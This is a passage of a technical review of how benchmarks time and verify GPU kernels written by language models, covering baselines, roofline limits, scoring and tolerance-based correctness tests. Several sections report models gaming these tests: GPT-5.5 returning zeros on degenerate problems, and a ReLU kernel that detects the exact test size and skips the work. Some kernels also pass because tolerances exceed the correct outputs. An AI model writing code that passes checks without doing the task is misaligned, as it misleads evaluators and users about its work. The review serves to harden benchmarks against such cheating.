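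That delay can hide most of a real gain. Suppose a new kernel takes 10 microseconds and the old one takes 20. If the timer covers $n$ launches and one wait of 130 microseconds, the measured speedup is

$$\frac{20n+130}{10n+130}.$$

This is 1.07 for a single launch and 1.88 for 100 launches, which is much closer to the true value of 2. *KernelFoundry* (2026), an evolutionary kernel-writing system, had the same problem with very fast kernels. It now does enough runs to fill at least one second of warm-up and one second of measurement.

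The same fixed costs also make the timings of short kernels noisier. *Autotuning GPU Thread Block Sizes for Large-Scale Stencil Applications* (2026) notes that this noise matters little for a whole program unless those kernels account for much of its running time. It matters more when an agent must choose between two versions of one small kernel. *OptiML* uses the median of several timings and discards any improvement below a minimum size, but picking the fastest of many noisy timings still introduces bias.

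### How three benchmarks time kernels

*SOL-ExecBench* controls most of these errors. It locks the clock of its B200 GPUs and runs one measurement at a time on each. It times runs with CUDA events, markers in the GPU's queue that the GPU timestamps as it reaches them. Each of three trials has 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs. Before every timed run, the evaluator writes zeros to a 256-megabyte buffer, roughly twice the size of the chip's main cache, and copies the inputs to new addresses. It also forces synchronisation to catch unfinished work. The reported time is the mean of the three trials. A mean is more sensitive than a median to one unusually slow run, though a locked clock and exclusive use of the GPU should make such runs rarer.

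*Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) uses a lighter procedure for ten scientific computing tasks on an Apple M1 Pro. The evaluator makes three warm-up runs and ten timed runs, using the GPU's own start and end times, and reports the median. A median removes the effect of a few bad runs, but it cannot correct a session in which the chip was hot throughout. Results at a single problem size, expressed as a share of the hardware limit, varied by tens of percentage points between sessions because of heat and cache contents. Gallego therefore re-measured the original kernel and all three models' kernels in one fresh session and relied on the ratios between them.

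*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Huawei's benchmark for its Ascend 910B2 chip, also reports time instead of cycles. It contains 53 operations, from simple activation functions to attention, with 20 public test cases for each. The evaluator warms the chip with large matrix multiplications until it reaches its sustained peak clock state, and clears the cache between timed runs. It takes each kernel's time from the chip's profiler, which leaves out launch overhead on the host, and starts a fresh process for each operation so that nothing carries over.

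The test cases cover some of the memory behaviour that Anthropic's simulator leaves out. At least half of each operation's public cases have an input whose innermost dimension is not a multiple of 512 bytes, so the chip has to break its memory transfers into slower pieces. By the team's analysis, data movement is the main bottleneck in 63% of all cases.

The headline score combines speed with compilation and correctness. For each operation, a kernel earns 20 points for compiling and up to 30 for correct output. The remaining 50 depend on how its running time compares with a baseline and an estimated hardware limit. A kernel that is correct on every case but only as fast as the baseline scores 75 out of 100.

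Careful timing takes up little of an agent's working time. In a typical workload measured by *KREX* (2026), a system for sharing GPUs between kernel agents, one benchmarking command took 2.6 seconds. Start-up and compilation took 81% of that, and the timed runs took 0.22 seconds. Only the timed runs need the GPU to themselves, so several agents can share one GPU if they take turns doing timed runs.

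### When fewer cycles do not save time or energy

Large matrix multiplications can draw so much power that the GPU reaches its limit, about 1,000 watts on a B200. The chip then lowers its clock to stay within it. If the power stays at the cap $P_{\text{cap}}$, a kernel that uses energy $E$ takes

$$t\approx\frac{E}{P_{\text{cap}}}.$$

The cycle count no longer determines the time on its own, because the clock frequency depends on how much energy each cycle uses.

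Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, built a matrix multiplication kernel around this fact. On matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, it used 5.6% less energy than the best kernel in NVIDIA's library. It took 0.6% more cycles but ran 5.19% faster, so its average clock speed must have been about 5.8% higher, and a benchmark based on cycle counts would have ranked NVIDIA's slower kernel first.

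The saving came from moving less data. Programmers usually ignore memory transfers that happen while the arithmetic units are busy, since they add no cycles. But such transfers accounted for 17.9% of the energy used by PyTorch's default kernel, and the new design cut the share to 12.6%. A faster clock offsets part of the benefit because it needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy each operation uses. Across 60 matrix shapes from real language models, the average speedup was 4.94% on the B200, 6.64% on an H100 and 2.12% on a workstation GPU.

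Clock locking can hide such a gain. NVIDIA's kernel profiler fixes the clock at a base frequency by default, and Liu and colleagues warn that this makes it misjudge designs that use a few extra cycles to save energy. Chu and Li, by contrast, note that an optimised program may draw less power and run at a higher clock, and they treat the resulting speedup as an error to remove.

Whether to lock the GPU's clock depends on what the measurement is for. A locked clock is better for finding out whether a code change saved work. But if the change lets the clock run faster, someone who runs large multiplications all day on an unlocked GPU gets a real gain. In a short test on an unlocked GPU, it is hard to tell whether a speedup came from saved work or a higher clock, because the clock also depends on how hot the previous program left the chip. This problem only affects kernels that run near the power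 cap. Many small benchmark kernels don't reach the cap because they finish too quickly or spend too much time waiting for memory.

Two kernels can also take the same time but use different amounts of energy. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) compared an agent rewarded only for speed with one also rewarded for saving energy, on the simple activation function Swish. Both found kernels 2.52 times as fast as the baseline, with the same memory traffic. The first agent's kernel used 2,038 millijoules and the second's used 1,802, or 11.6% less. A benchmark that records only time would have scored them equally, though this is a preliminary result for one function.

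## Speedup over what: baselines and hardware limits

A speedup is the baseline's time divided by the kernel's, so a slower baseline raises it just as a faster kernel does. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists contest speedups of 409× to 1,958× over a PyTorch reference. Ratios this large are hard to interpret because benchmark designers often write the reference only to define the correct output. *SOL-ExecBench* treats its reference as a functional specification and uses a separate, faster program as the baseline.

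The choice of baseline can matter even when both baselines are optimised. Qu and colleagues' kernels ran 11.2 times as fast as torch.compile's output on the team's own GPUs, and 4.47 times as fast as SOL-ExecBench's baseline, with official timings used for most problems. In the gap between these speedups, the team attributes a factor of about 1.19 to its GPUs' higher clock speed and about 2.11 to torch.compile being the slower baseline.

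A compiler can also be a weaker baseline than ordinary PyTorch, which runs each operation separately ("eager mode"). In the original KernelBench experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 beat eager PyTorch on 12% of Level 1 problems but beat torch.compile on 38%. The compiled programs have a fixed overhead on every run, which makes up a large share of the runtime for small kernels.

### Averaging speedups

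KernelBench's $\text{fast}_p$ is the share of problems with a correct kernel more than $p$ times as fast as the baseline. It ignores how far a kernel exceeds the threshold, so at $p=1$, speedups of 1.01 and 100 count the same. It is usually reported with the geometric mean, the $N$th root of the product of $N$ speedups. If one kernel doubles the speed and another halves it, their geometric mean speedup is 1, whereas the arithmetic mean is 1.25. If two systems solve the same problems, the baseline's times cancel in the ratio of their geometric means. A slow baseline therefore doesn't change their relative standing, but it can raise both means from below 1 to above it.

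The geometric mean reduces the effect of extreme results but does not remove it. If four kernels have speedups of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a fifth reaches 100, the geometric mean is about 2.4, compared with an arithmetic mean of about 20.8.

| Summary | First four kernels | All five |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.95 | 20.76 |
| Geometric mean | 0.94 | 2.40 |
| Median | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| $\text{fast}_1$ | 25% | 40% |

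One outlier matters less when there are many problems. Qu and colleagues' largest speedup on the 209 published problems was 1,062. Dropping it would lower their geometric mean only from 4.40 to about 4.29, whereas it alone would add about 5 to an arithmetic mean. Their median was 3.78.

A few outliers can still change a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found three Level 2 problems in KernelBench whose correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 exploited this by writing kernels that return zeros, for speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. The team excluded all three problems, which would have raised the model's mean Level 2 speedup from 0.85x to about 0.98x.

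Mean speedup also depends on how failed problems are counted. Zhang and colleagues average only over the problems a model solved, so a stricter test can raise the mean. When they tightened the numerical tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's correctness on Level 1 fell from 99% to 83%, while its mean speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. Most of the kernels removed by the stricter test were slow ones that add up many numbers, which causes rounding errors to build up.

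*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a set of 32 program-optimisation tasks, counts a failed task as a speedup of 1 when calculating its geometric mean speedup. Its main score is the fraction of the baseline's running time that the agent saves. A speedup of 2 scores 0.5 and a speedup of 100 scores 0.99, so no single result can dominate.

A median shows the typical kernel better than any mean. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), the correct kernels had a median speedup of 1.0008× over eager PyTorch, and 46.6% of them were slower than it.

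### A faster baseline for KernelBench

Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and Stanford, tested how much KernelBench scores depend on one PyTorch setting. Seven models each wrote five kernels per problem for the 250 problems, and only the fastest correct kernel counted towards a model's score on each problem. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot, and the kernels ran on an NVIDIA H200.

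The setting controls how the GPU multiplies matrices of 32-bit numbers. By default, the GPU uses its general arithmetic units. In TF32 mode, it keeps the range of the 32-bit format but rounds the inputs to fewer digits, which lets it use its tensor cores, built for matrix multiplication. Large multiplications can run up to eight times as fast, with little loss of accuracy for neural networks.

PyTorch users can turn on TF32 with one line of code, but KernelBench's standard protocol leaves it off. A model could therefore beat the baseline by turning on TF32 inside its kernel and calling NVIDIA's matrix library.

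GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, had a geometric mean speedup of 1.43 under the standard protocol. Its speedup fell to 0.88 when the team turned TF32 on for the baseline and added hidden correctness tests. With these changes, no model averaged above 1 at any level.

The effect of each change varied by level. On Level 2, where matrix multiplications and convolutions take most of the time, the TF32 baseline cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85. On Level 1, the hidden tests lowered the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the TF32 baseline then reduced it by a further 23%, to 0.90. Many Level 1 problems contain no matrix multiplication, so TF32 cannot speed up their baselines. On Level 3, TF32 was again the main cause of the fall, and the final speedup was 0.92.

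The new baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59 problems (37 of them in Level 2), about a quarter of the benchmark. The average fell because of these large drops.

The team also ran a control in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses tensor cores by default. GPT-5.5's speedup in this format was 1.63 on Level 2 and 1.12 on Level 3. This supports the view that the models can write useful kernels and that the old baseline exaggerated how often they did so in 32-bit arithmetic. The comparison is imperfect because the models wrote new kernels for BF16, and GPT-5.5 solved only 84.5% of the Level 2 problems, compared with 99% in 32-bit.

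In the control, one problem follows a matrix multiplication with four small operations. GPT-5.5's fused kernel for it had a speedup of 1.70 in BF16 but only 0.21 against the TF32 baseline, meaning it took almost five times as long as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues explain that fusion saves a smaller share of the time in TF32, but that would only account for a speedup near 1. Something else must have slowed the kernel down, possibly a multiplication that ran without tensor cores.

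The new baseline may be harsh on some kernels. The models received the standard KernelBench prompt, and the team concedes that its correction penalises those that leave multiplication to NVIDIA's library. The baseline is also lenient in one respect, because it uses eager PyTorch, and torch.compile would probably have been faster on Levels 2 and 3.

The figure of 0.88 is also not an upper limit on what agents can do, because each model wrote its kernels in a single turn, without seeing compiler errors, test results or timings. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, describes agents that could test and revise their work for three weeks. The system, built by the coding-tool company Cursor and tested with NVIDIA, beat SOL-ExecBench's optimised baseline on 149 of 235 problems, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.38. Its matrix multiplication kernel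 reached only 86% of the performance of NVIDIA's hand-tuned library.

### Deriving a hardware limit

A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by comparing a kernel with the shortest time the chip allows. Suppose a computation needs $F$ arithmetic operations and has to move $B$ bytes to or from main memory. If the chip can perform at most $\Pi$ operations and move at most $\beta$ bytes per second, the limit is

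$$T_{\text{SOL}}=\max\left(\frac{F}{\Pi},\frac{B}{\beta}\right).$$

SOL stands for "speed of light". The formula takes the larger of the two times because a chip can calculate while it moves data. Engineers call this the roofline model.

Scaling Intelligence Lab works through the multiplication of two BF16 matrices with 4,096 rows and columns on an H100. Each of the $4{,}096^2$ outputs needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, which makes $2\times4{,}096^3\approx137$ billion operations. The chip must read two matrices and write one, at two bytes per number, or about 101 million bytes. Its peak rates are about 990 trillion operations and 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so

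$$\frac{137\times10^{9}}{990\times10^{12}}\approx0.138\text{ ms},\qquad\frac{101\times10^{6}}{3.35\times10^{12}}\approx0.030\text{ ms}.$$

The minimum runtime is 0.138 milliseconds, set by the chip's arithmetic speed. Multiplying two $N \times N$ matrices takes $N/3$ operations per byte moved, and this chip can perform about 296 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Memory bandwidth is therefore the bottleneck for matrices with fewer than about 890 rows.

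The operations and bytes in longer programs are harder to count by hand. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes the NVIDIA tool that computes the limits for SOL-ExecBench. A language model translates the program into simple loops, and the tool checks the translation by comparing its output with the original's. Ordinary code then counts the operations and bytes. Asking a model for the limit directly was less reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 83% of 270 KernelBench problems, and 20 of its 46 wrong answers were off by more than a factor of ten.

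The computed limit depends on which memory transfers the tool counts. The table gives the geometric mean of PyTorch's running time divided by this limit, which is the speedup over PyTorch that a kernel running at the limit would achieve.

| Assumption about memory | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every operation reads from and writes to main memory | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Fused operations, unlimited cache | 4.3 | 21.6 |
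| Fused operations, cache of realistic size | 1.9 | 10.5 |

A fused kernel can beat the first row by keeping intermediate results on the chip, so that row is not a true limit. The second row is a true limit but may be unreachable, because a real cache often cannot hold all the data and the kernel has to read some of it again. Accounting for these repeated reads more than halves the apparent room for improvement on Level 1.

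*CUDABench* (2026) also scores kernels with the roofline model, but it sets each kernel's limit from that kernel's own measured operations and data movement. On an A40 GPU, optimising one kernel increased its arithmetic rate 2.6-fold and raised its score from 0.4% to 78.6%. The score rose much more than the rate because the two versions had different ratios of arithmetic to data movement, and so different limits. A kernel that moved twice as much data as necessary at full memory speed could still score close to 100%. SOL-ExecBench avoids this by using the same limit for every kernel that solves a given problem at a given input size.

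### The SOL score

SOL-ExecBench combines the hardware limit with a baseline. If the baseline takes $T_b$ and the kernel takes $T_k$, a correct kernel scores

$$S=\frac{T_b-T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k-T_{\text{SOL}})+(T_b-T_{\text{SOL}})}.$$

A wrong kernel scores 0, while a correct one scores 0.5 if it is as fast as the baseline and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit. The benchmark takes the arithmetic mean of the scores across its problems, which is safe because no score can exceed 1.

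Take the matrix multiplication above, with its limit of 0.138 milliseconds, and suppose the baseline takes 0.238. A kernel that takes 0.163 milliseconds has a speedup of 1.46 and scores

$$S=\frac{0.238-0.138}{(0.163-0.138)+(0.238-0.138)}=\frac{0.100}{0.125}=0.80.$$

If the baseline took 1.38 milliseconds instead, a kernel with the same speedup of 1.46 would take 0.945 milliseconds and score only 0.61, because much more improvement would be possible. When the limit is far below both times, the score is close to $s/(1+s)$ for a speedup of $s$. This matches one kernel from Lin and colleagues, which was 39% faster than the baseline and scored 0.58.

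NVIDIA's own agents reached a median score of 0.732 across the 235 problems, where 0.5 meant matching the PyTorch reference. NVIDIA then made the agents' solutions the new baseline, so those solutions would now score 0.5. The median of 0.56 that Lin and colleagues reported in April 2026 uses this harder baseline, so it does not show a decline from 0.732. By November, Qu and colleagues had mean scores of 0.823 on single operations, 0.819 on fused operations and 0.910 on low-precision kernels.

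In the NVIDIA experiment, speedup over PyTorch was also a poor measure of the room left for improvement. Across all input sizes, the agents' speedup had almost no correlation with their distance from the hardware limit ($r=0.10$ on logarithmic scales). Some kernels ran ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times as long as the hardware limit allows.

SOL-ExecBench offers a second correlation as validation, but it is weaker evidence. The score correlates at 0.98 with the fraction $h$ of the gap between the reference and the limit that a kernel closes. When the reference is the baseline, the formula reduces to

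$$S=\frac{1}{2-h},$$

so the two have to agree. The correlation cannot show that the computed limits are right or that the score predicts usefulness.

The score can also give agents that learn from it little reward for improving a kernel that is already much faster than the baseline. On SOL-ExecBench's low-precision problems, a perfect kernel would be about 38 times as fast as the baseline. With a gap of that size, doubling the speedup from 10 to 20 halves the running time but raises the score only from 0.93 to 0.98. Qu and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean speedup as the reward for most of the run.

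### Where a computed limit can be wrong

Some errors make the limit too high, so a legitimate kernel can beat it. *SOLAR* accounts for the sizes of the inputs but not their values, so it misses shortcuts that the values allow. The three KernelBench problems whose output is always zero are an extreme case, because a kernel can write the zeros without doing any of the arithmetic *SOLAR* would count.

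The program may also use more operations than necessary, as with the 1,092-cycle estimate for Anthropic's test. Huang and colleagues found that the best order for one chain of matrix multiplications from a DeepSeek model needs about half the operations of the left-to-right order. A limit calculated from the left-to-right order would be too high for a kernel that reorders the work. A faulty translation could go unnoticed and cause a similar error, since the tool compares outputs only on sampled inputs.

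The minimum runtime calculated for a kernel can also depend on the chip's clock speed. A kernel limited by arithmetic on a B200 running at 1,965 MHz could finish in about 76% of the minimum time calculated for a B200 locked at 1,500 MHz. A kernel can also beat a limit that assumes reads from main memory if an earlier run left its inputs in the cache.

Other errors make the limit too low. The simple formula assumes perfect use of the arithmetic units, perfect reuse of data and no launch overhead. Heat or a power cap can also keep a chip from sustaining its peak rates. A score below 1 may therefore reflect an unreachable target as well as a poor kernel.

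### Using the limit as an alarm

If a kernel's measured result is faster than the hardware limit, the limit or the measurement is wrong, or the kernel skipped some of the work. SOL-ExecBench treats such a result as a reason to check both the limit and the kernel. The Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends also scrutinising kernels that only match the limit, since even well-optimised kernels are usually slower.

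A reported speedup can be checked against the chip's memory bandwidth. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 produced a ReLU kernel with a reported speedup of 374. The kernel returned its input unchanged, which gave the right answer because the values happened to be all positive. The input holds 1.61 billion 32-bit numbers, so reading it and writing an output of the same size moves 12.9 billion bytes. This takes at least 2.7 milliseconds at the H200's 4.8 trillion bytes per second. A real speedup of 374 would therefore require PyTorch to take about a second on the same operation. PyTorch takes about 7 milliseconds for KernelBench's enlarged ReLU test on an H100, a slower chip.

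Checking a kernel's runtime against the hardware limit misses false speedups when the runtime stays above that limit. On KernelBench's Level 3, eager PyTorch takes on average 54.6 times as long as the fused limit, so a kernel that faked a tenfold speedup on a typical problem would look physically possible. A limit that accounts for cache misses would narrow this gap, but the evaluator would still have to check the kernel's output and how it was timed.

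## Testing a kernel against a reference implementation

KernelBench and the benchmarks modelled on it check a kernel against the reference implementation in five steps:

1. The evaluator builds both programs from the same random seed, so that any layers with random weights start out identical.
2. It draws random inputs of a fixed size, usually from a single distribution. In the version of KernelBench that Zhang and colleagues tested, these are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
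3. It runs both programs on the same inputs.
4. It compares the outputs number by number and rejects the kernel if any pair differs by more than the tolerance.
5. It repeats the test with new inputs, five times in the original KernelBench, and times the kernel only if every comparison succeeds.

Integer results can be compared exactly. Anthropic's accelerator test uses 32-bit integers that wrap around on overflow. Adding them in any order gives the same total, so a correct kernel matches the reference in every bit. The test's hash also makes errors easy to detect, because a mistake in an early round almost always changes the final numbers.

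Floating-point numbers keep only a limited number of digits, and the chip rounds after each operation. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so the order of a sum can change its result:

$$(10^8+1)-10^8=0,\qquad(10^8-10^8)+1=1.$$

A fast kernel nearly always adds numbers in a different order from the reference, because it splits the sum across thousands of threads. The order can change how floating-point results round, so a test that required an exact match would reject most good kernels.

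The right tolerance depends on the computation. Let $u$ be the largest relative error of a single rounding, about $6\times10^{-8}$ for 32-bit numbers. In a sum of $n$ positive terms, the worst-case relative error is about $nu$. If the errors are as likely to be positive as negative, they mostly cancel and the total grows only as $\sqrt{n}\,u$. For a million terms, these estimates are 6% and 0.006%. Budanaz and colleagues include the square root in their benchmark's tolerance, so it rises with the length of the sum. They also limit the combined error of the whole output, since many errors within the tolerance can still add up.

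### How likely a wrong kernel is to pass

Suppose a kernel gives wrong output on a fraction $p$ of the inputs that the evaluator might draw. If the evaluator draws $n$ inputs independently, the kernel passes every test with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of inputs that give wrong output | 5 tests | 32 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 10% | 59% | 3.4% | below 0.001% |
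| 1% | 95% | 72% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 97% | 37% |

Five tests reliably catch only kernels that are wrong on a large share of inputs. If a kernel is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the evaluator needs roughly $3/p$ tests to bring the kernel's chance of passing below 5%, or about 300 tests for a kernel that is wrong on 1% of inputs.

These figures apply only to inputs like the ones in the test. If every test input lies between 0 and 1, a kernel that mishandles negative numbers has $p=0$ and passes any number of tests. A user whose data includes negative numbers could get a wrong answer every time.

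Testing a kernel on more random inputs from the same distribution often reveals few additional faults. Each input is a whole array, often of millions of numbers, so a random input tends to trigger a given fault either almost always or almost never. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 838 AI-written kernels for KernelBench problems, drawn from three public collections.

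| Test inputs | Kernels that failed |
|---|---|
| 5 ordinary random draws | 177 |
| 32 ordinary random draws | 179 |
| 32 draws from eight different distributions | 289 |
| 32 draws with boundary values, such as zeros and very large numbers | 309 |

Of the 548 kernels that passed the five ordinary draws, 136 (25%) failed some later test in the 32-bit format. Not all of these failures are programming errors. One kernel added $10^{-12}$ before taking a reciprocal square root, a common safeguard against dividing by zero, and so differed from the reference only on extremely small numbers. Another 362 kernels failed only on 16-bit inputs, nearly all because they did not run. This matters to someone who needs 16-bit arithmetic, but it does not make the 32-bit results wrong.

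### Wrong kernels that passed

Zhang and colleagues published the code of GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which had a reported 374-fold speedup. The kernel first checks whether the input has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the exact size of the test. If it does, the kernel returns the input unchanged. Otherwise it runs a genuine ReLU, so the kernel would have passed tests at other sizes. Testing it with negative numbers at the original size exposed the shortcut, with errors of up to 1.

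KernelBench's prompt to the model includes the code that generates the test inputs, which shows their size and that none are negative. Zhang and colleagues call the shortcut deliberate. The size check supports this reading, since code written on the assumption that the shortcut always works would not need a correct alternative.

Other kernels passed because the right answer was smaller than the tolerance. Softmax turns a row of $N$ numbers into positive fractions that sum to 1:

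$$y_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_j}}.$$

KernelBench's softmax problem has rows of 393,216 numbers, so the average output is about 0.0000025. The absolute tolerance for 16-bit arithmetic is 0.01, about 4,000 times as large, so a kernel that returns all zeros passes the test.

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports two such kernels among its own results. One scored a speedup of 283 after writing only 0.3% of its output, and its rows summed to 0.0026. The team investigated it because that speedup is physically impossible for an operation limited by memory bandwidth. The other applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 numbers, so each row summed to 384. Its speedup of 1.74 looked plausible, and the team treated it as their best result for two days. An array of zeros passed on 4 of the 60 Level 1 problems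 they examined, or on 2 with the stricter 32-bit tolerance of 0.0001.

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, prove that a kernel returning all zeros must pass the 32-bit softmax test. With inputs between 0 and 1, each exponential is at most $e$ and the sum over a row of $N$ values is at least $N$, so no correct output can exceed $e/N\approx0.000007$, which is within the test's tolerance. The same test accepted a kernel that skipped half of the output and one that stored every value one place too far to the right. Longer rows make the correct outputs smaller, so enlarging a softmax problem to get reliable timings, as KernelBench v0.1 did with many problems, weakens the correctness test.

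Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a similar failure on an AMD MI300X. The start-up's agent combined a matrix multiplication, dropout (which sets random values to zero during training) and a softmax in one kernel, which was reported to be 104.89 times faster. The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of shared memory (a small, fast memory on the chip), 256 bytes over the limit. AMD's older runtime software launched it anyway, and it returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds. The multiplication alone needs about 69 billion operations, so finishing in that time would require 3.4 quadrillion operations per second, far above the chip's peak for 32-bit numbers.

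The garbage output passed because the correct outputs averaged about 0.00006 and the tolerance was 0.001. It also passed when the team repeated the test by hand with their existing safeguards. They then added a determinism check, which runs the kernel several times on the same input and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. The faulty kernel failed this check because the memory it read changed between runs.

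A determinism check misses any kernel that gives the same wrong answer every time. It can also reject a good kernel whose threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Wafer classifies its case as reward hacking, meaning the agent raised its score without doing the task. But an agent that miscounted the kernel's memory could have written the same code, and the article gives no evidence of intent.

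Budanaz and colleagues searched for such weaknesses systematically when they built HPCAgent-Bench. They took 494 of its 722 kernels from existing benchmarks, and on 18 of these, an answer that ignored its input had passed. They repaired the inputs of 201 adopted kernels and 24 of their own, though not all of them had this fault. An automatic check now tests every new kernel for this fault.

### More varied inputs

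KernelBench's maintainers have made similar fixes. According to Scaling Intelligence Lab, version 0.1 reordered operations that cancelled each other out. For example, a softmax had been applied after each row was averaged to a single number, so the result was always 1. The update also added an optional generator that draws test inputs from several distributions, including ones with negative numbers and occasional very large values.

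KernelBench-Verified (Zhang et al.) requires a kernel to give correct output on each test input and on three altered versions that the model never sees.

| Input | Faults it is meant to expose |
|---|---|
| Original | Basic errors |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that grow with the numbers |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Division by values near zero |
| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that assume positive numbers |

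On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven models had a kernel that passed on the original input but failed on another version of it. Negated inputs exposed the most failures. The hidden tests were the only correction that mattered on 29 of the 35 problems (11.6% of all 250), while the faster TF32 baseline also mattered on the other 6 (2.4%). Of those 29, 26 are from Level 1, where single operations leave the most room for shortcuts.

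The other versions exposed mistakes that look accidental. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is algebraically correct, but it can subtract two large, nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error. The kernel's largest error was below 0.0001 on the original input but 0.236 on the tripled one.

Four fixed transformations still miss some cheats. Two language models reviewed the code of 453 kernels that had passed all the tests and beaten the baseline. Both flagged the same six, and Zhang and colleagues judged four of them to be cheats. One, with a speedup of 8.3, averaged a loss over a table of about a billion predictions but matched the 32,768 target values to rows instead of columns. With random predictions, every row and column has about the same average, so the mistake barely changed the result. A table in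 which the rows differed would have exposed it.

Another of the four is less clearly wrong. It computes running products and stops once a product reaches zero, leaving the rest of the row as zeros. Multiplying zero by any finite number gives zero, so the output is wrong only if an infinite or undefined value appears later in the row.

The hidden tests also use the same loose tolerance. Budanaz and colleagues report that an answer that ignores its input still passes KernelBench-Verified's check on 14 problems. This can happen with softmax because, at the size above, even tripled inputs give outputs of at most $e^3/393{,}216\approx0.00005$. That is well below the tolerance of 0.001, so an answer of all zeros would pass on all four versions.

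Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by dividing the size of the error by the size of the correct output:

$$\frac{\lVert k(x)-r(x)\rVert}{\lVert r(x)\rVert}<0.02.$$

An array of zeros scores 1 on this measure, however small the correct numbers are. They also require the largest single error to be below 5% of the largest correct value, because a few large errors may barely change an average over millions of numbers. Where an operation has a known property, they test that too. Checking that softmax rows sum to 1 would have caught both of their faulty kernels.

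### Varied sizes and more precise references

KernelBench-Verified leaves array sizes unchanged, because writing code for known sizes is standard practice in kernel engineering. A kernel meant for general use must also work at other sizes. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tests this with seeded fuzzing, which generates many random cases from a stored starting number so that anyone can replay a failure.

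For each operation, a schema lists the allowed dimensions and which inputs must share them, such as the inner dimension in matrix multiplication. The lists deliberately include awkward sizes such as 1, 3 and 1,025. The reference runs on an ordinary processor in 64-bit arithmetic, and the evaluator rounds its result to the kernel's own format. Each operation and format has its own absolute tolerance.

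Sarkar tested the method on 15 correct kernels and 9 containing a planted mistake of a kind language models are known to make. With 30 cases per kernel in each of two number formats, the method flagged all nine faulty kernels and none of the correct ones. On an extended set of 10 faulty and 16 correct kernels, its verdicts were the same on five types of GPU.

One of the faulty softmax kernels shows why input sizes matter. It processes each row in a block whose length is a power of two and fills the unused places with 0 instead of minus infinity. Since $e^0=1$, each unused place adds 1 to the sum. For a row of three zeros, each output should be 1/3 but is 1/4. A row of 256 numbers fills its block exactly, so its outputs are correct. The kernel failed on 0 of 10 cases with regular sizes and on 6 of 10 with boundary sizes. Sarkar's companion study, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*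 (2026), compared seven ways of choosing inputs on the extended set. Using only boundary sizes found the most faults, with no false alarms.

The evidence that ordinary checks would miss these faults is weaker. One planted mistake doubles the output of GELU, an activation function. At an input of 1, the faulty kernel returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, which even a tolerance of 0.01 would reject. Li and colleagues ran eleven testing strategies, adapted to Sarkar's format, on the extended set. Every strategy, including the one that used five random draws and a tolerance of 0.01, caught all ten faulty kernels. The set is therefore too easy to show that fuzzing beats simpler methods. Because Sarkar planted the faults, the set also cannot show how often agents make such mistakes.

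*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) uses basic checks that do not depend on a tolerance. They test whether a kernel treats infinite and undefined values as the reference does, gives the same answer on every run and works at sizes other than those the benchmark lists. In a collection of kernels that had passed a benchmark's check, 39.5% failed at least one of these checks, and the share was 62.1% when tests that depend on a tolerance were included. Even the lower figure is not an error rate for the benchmark's own task, because a kernel written only for the listed sizes can fail the size check while giving correct output at those sizes.

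### Correct kernels that fail

Stricter tests also reject good kernels. Martínez and Sorensen submitted a textbook matrix-vector multiplication to KernelBench, and the checker rejected it because its output differed from PyTorch's by 53.5. The kernel added about a million products from left to right, while PyTorch added them in another order. With Kahan summation, which tracks the digits lost to rounding, the difference fell to about 0.03.

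Martínez and Sorensen describe the outputs as "of order one", but if the inputs were uniform between 0 and 1, each output would be about 262,000. The difference of 53.5 would then be only about 0.02% of the output, or twice the relative tolerance.

They also found five matrix multiplication kernels that failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 but passed at 0.001. All five used the less precise TF32 mode and passed at the stricter tolerance once they used full 32-bit precision. Whether the TF32 versions are correct depends on how much precision the user needs, which the PyTorch reference does not specify.

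The reference is sometimes less accurate than the kernel being tested. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) tested kernels from three widely used open-source libraries and found that PyTorch's default tolerances flagged 24% of runs of correct kernels from one of them, Liger-Kernel. In one flagged run, the kernel's output of 0.00146484 was much closer to the 64-bit result of 0.00146491 than the 16-bit PyTorch reference's output of 0.0018158 was.

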